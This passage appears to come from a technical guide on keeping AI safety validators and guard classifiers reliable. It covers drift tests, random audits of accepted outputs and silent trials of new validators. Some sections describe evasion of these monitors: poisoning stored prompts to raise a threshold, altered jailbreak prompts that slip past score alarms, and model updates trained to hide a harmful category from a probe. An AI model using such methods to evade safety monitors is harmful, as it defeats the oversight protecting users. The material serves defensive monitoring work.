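This repair also depends on the stored prompts being harmless. Suppose the new threshold may flag at most 1% of 1,000 stored prompts, which is ten. If an attacker slips in ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts account for all ten flags, and the threshold ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. In the experiment, the probe then flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

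### Comparing scores without labels

A team should rerun the validator on stored outputs, since any change in their scores comes from the validator. The team should also compare the scores of recent outputs with stored scores from the same version of the validator, which shows changes caused by the inputs or the generator. Neither comparison needs new labels.

The best check on stored outputs is to count how many good ones the validator now flags. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested several checks on 156 combinations of model update and layer. Counting flags on stored harmless prompts detected 93.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and gave an unnecessary warning in 11.4% of the others. A general test for any difference in scores detected 96.6% but warned unnecessarily in 45.7% of the others. A check based on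 AUC detected only 1.9%.

For recent outputs, a common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$, the test statistic is the largest gap between the recent and stored shares:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{stored}}(x)\right|$$

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* applied this test to the latest 100 or 200 scores from four safety classifiers. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a new kind, such as jailbreaks or reworded harmful requests. In 694 of 800 runs, the test raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average.

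The other 106 runs produced false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. Every change eventually triggered an alarm, but the test was easy because the prompts switched abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful. The test also measured only how well the method detects a change in scores, and scores can change without any loss of accuracy.

Partial changes are much harder to detect. If a share $m$ of recent outputs comes from a new source and the rest are like the stored ones, $D$ can't exceed $m$ except by chance. A fault that affects 2% of outputs can therefore raise $D$ by at most 0.02, but the most sensitive alarm threshold for one of the classifiers was about 0.19. In a simulation, the test detected the change in 80% of runs only once about 20% of prompts had changed.

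CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, took about 930 prompts to detect a change affecting only 4% of prompts. But on more varied harmless traffic, it raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run of the experiment and hardly more false alarms than usual in another.

The stored scores must also represent ordinary traffic. When harmless prompts came from several sources, including creative writing and code, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on similarly mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

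### What a stable score distribution can hide

A method that reads only the scores can't distinguish a bad output that scores as safe from a good one. The same study used 22 attack prompts that researchers had altered until one of the classifiers accepted them. The alarm on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The small number of prompts is part of the reason, since another classifier gave most of them high scores and its alarm still went off in only 14 of 40 runs.

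Checking whether scores are stable also won't detect a change in which verdicts are correct. If a company stops allowing a kind of advice, the validator will keep giving that advice the same scores, and each time it accepts the advice, it will miss an output it should now reject.

An attacker who controls an update can exploit this. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, researchers trained updates to hide one category of harmful prompt from a probe without disturbing its other scores. For one of three categories, this worked in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUC check or the estimate of the false-alarm rate. A private set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss. The researchers designed that check after seeing the attack, so an attacker who expected it might do better. The result is still a good reason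 to store labelled bad outputs of every failure type, as well as good ones.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Privacy rules sometimes prevent people from reading a system's inputs. For such cases, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) trained models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right. They used 13 public datasets and always tested a predictor on one it hadn't seen in training, to imitate the move to unfamiliar traffic.

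The predictors ranked verdicts fairly well. With the best combination of predictor and guard, the fifth of verdicts rated most likely to be correct were right about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth rated least likely. But even the best-calibrated predictor gave probabilities that differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 points on average. So a team can't average these probabilities to estimate its guard's error rate, and Faulkner and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of accuracy in use.

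If people are allowed to read some outputs, the ranking could sort the outputs for stratified sampling. They would still have to label some of the verdicts that the predictor rates most likely to be correct, because the predictor and the guard may make the same mistakes.

### When to retest

Each label describes an output, so it stays valid when the validator changes. After updating the validator, a team can rerun it on the stored labelled outputs without collecting new labels. The team needs a full retest if the generator or the definition of a bad output changes. In a full retest, people label outputs from the new generator or relabel old outputs under the new definition, and the team measures both error rates again.

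| Event | What to do before relying on the validator |
|---|---|
| The validator, or a model whose activations it reads, gets any update | Rerun it on stored good outputs and on stored bad outputs of every failure type |
| A new generator, or more training of the current one | Run a full retest on the new generator's outputs |
| A new definition of a bad output | Relabel the stored outputs and run a full retest |
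| A new language, tool, document source or prompt format | Run stored cases with and without the new material, and read the outputs whose verdicts change |
| An unexplained change in scores or in the share of outputs flagged | Label a random sample of recent outputs, both accepted and rejected |
| No known change | Keep auditing accepted outputs at random |

A team that uses another company's model as a judge should ask for a fixed version, because otherwise the model may change without notice. If it can't get one, running the judge on the same stored outputs every day is an inexpensive way to notice an update.

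### Auditing accepted outputs

Reviewing only flagged outputs never reveals a miss, and it can't reliably show that misses have increased. The table shows results for 10,000 outputs checked by the example validator under normal conditions and after two different changes.

| Situation | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 495 | 10 |
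| The miss rate rises from 10% to 50% | 50 | 495 | 50 |
| The base rate falls from 1% to 0.56% | 50 | 497 | 6 |

Reviewers would see about 50 correct flags and 500 false alarms whether the validator had started to miss half of the bad outputs or still worked as well as before but had fewer bad outputs to catch. They could tell which had happened only by checking the outputs that the validator accepted.

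How many outputs to audit depends on how large a change the team needs to notice. Normally about 0.1% of the accepted outputs in this example are bad, so a random audit of 1,000 would find about one. If the miss rate rose to 50%, the audit would find about five. An alarm set at four or more bad outputs would go off in about 2% of normal audits and detect the change 77% of the time. At two minutes per output, each audit would take about 33 hours. An audit of 300 would be too small, since it would find no bad outputs 20% of the time even after the change.

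The number of labels needed to show that accepted outputs meet a target depends mainly on how far the true share of bad outputs is below the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that if 5% of accepted outputs are bad and the limit is 10%, labelling 179 of them gives an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the limit is met. Showing this separately for each of 50 groups of users or topics takes 450 labels per group, or 13,407 per group if the true share is 9%.

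Audits are also slow to detect changes. In one simulation, a monitor labelled 5% of traffic while 2.5% of the model's confident right answers became wrong. It detected the change within 2,000 observations only 11.3% of the time. Random audits can reveal unexpected problems, but a team therefore shouldn't rely on them to catch the effects of an update it knew about in advance.

### Running a new validator silently

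Before replacing a validator, the team can run the old and new ones on the same live outputs and act only on the old one's verdicts. The new validator must also run on the outputs that the old one rejects, or the comparison will leave out bad outputs that only the old one catches.

People then need to label only the outputs on which the old and new validators disagree. When the validators agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those outputs don't affect the difference between them. Suppose that out of 100,000 outputs, the new validator rejects 600 that the old one accepts, and accepts 500 that the old one rejects. Reviewers who don't know which validator rejected which output find 60 bad outputs among the 600 and 10 among the 500.

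The new validator would therefore catch 50 more bad outputs. It would also add 540 false alarms and remove 490, a net increase of 50. The team learns this by labeling 1,100 outputs on which the validators disagree. A random sample of that size would contain only about a dozen disagreements. These labels don't measure how many bad outputs both validators accept, so the team has to continue the random audits during the trial.

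The trial should last long enough to include the situations that matter, such as weekend traffic or the end of a billing period. It can't show how people or the generator would react to the new verdicts. During the trial, users don't reword requests that the new validator would have blocked, attackers don't look for its weaknesses, and the generator doesn't retry outputs that only the new validator rejects. To measure these effects, the team can then let the new validator decide on a small share of traffic and keep the old one ready to take over again.
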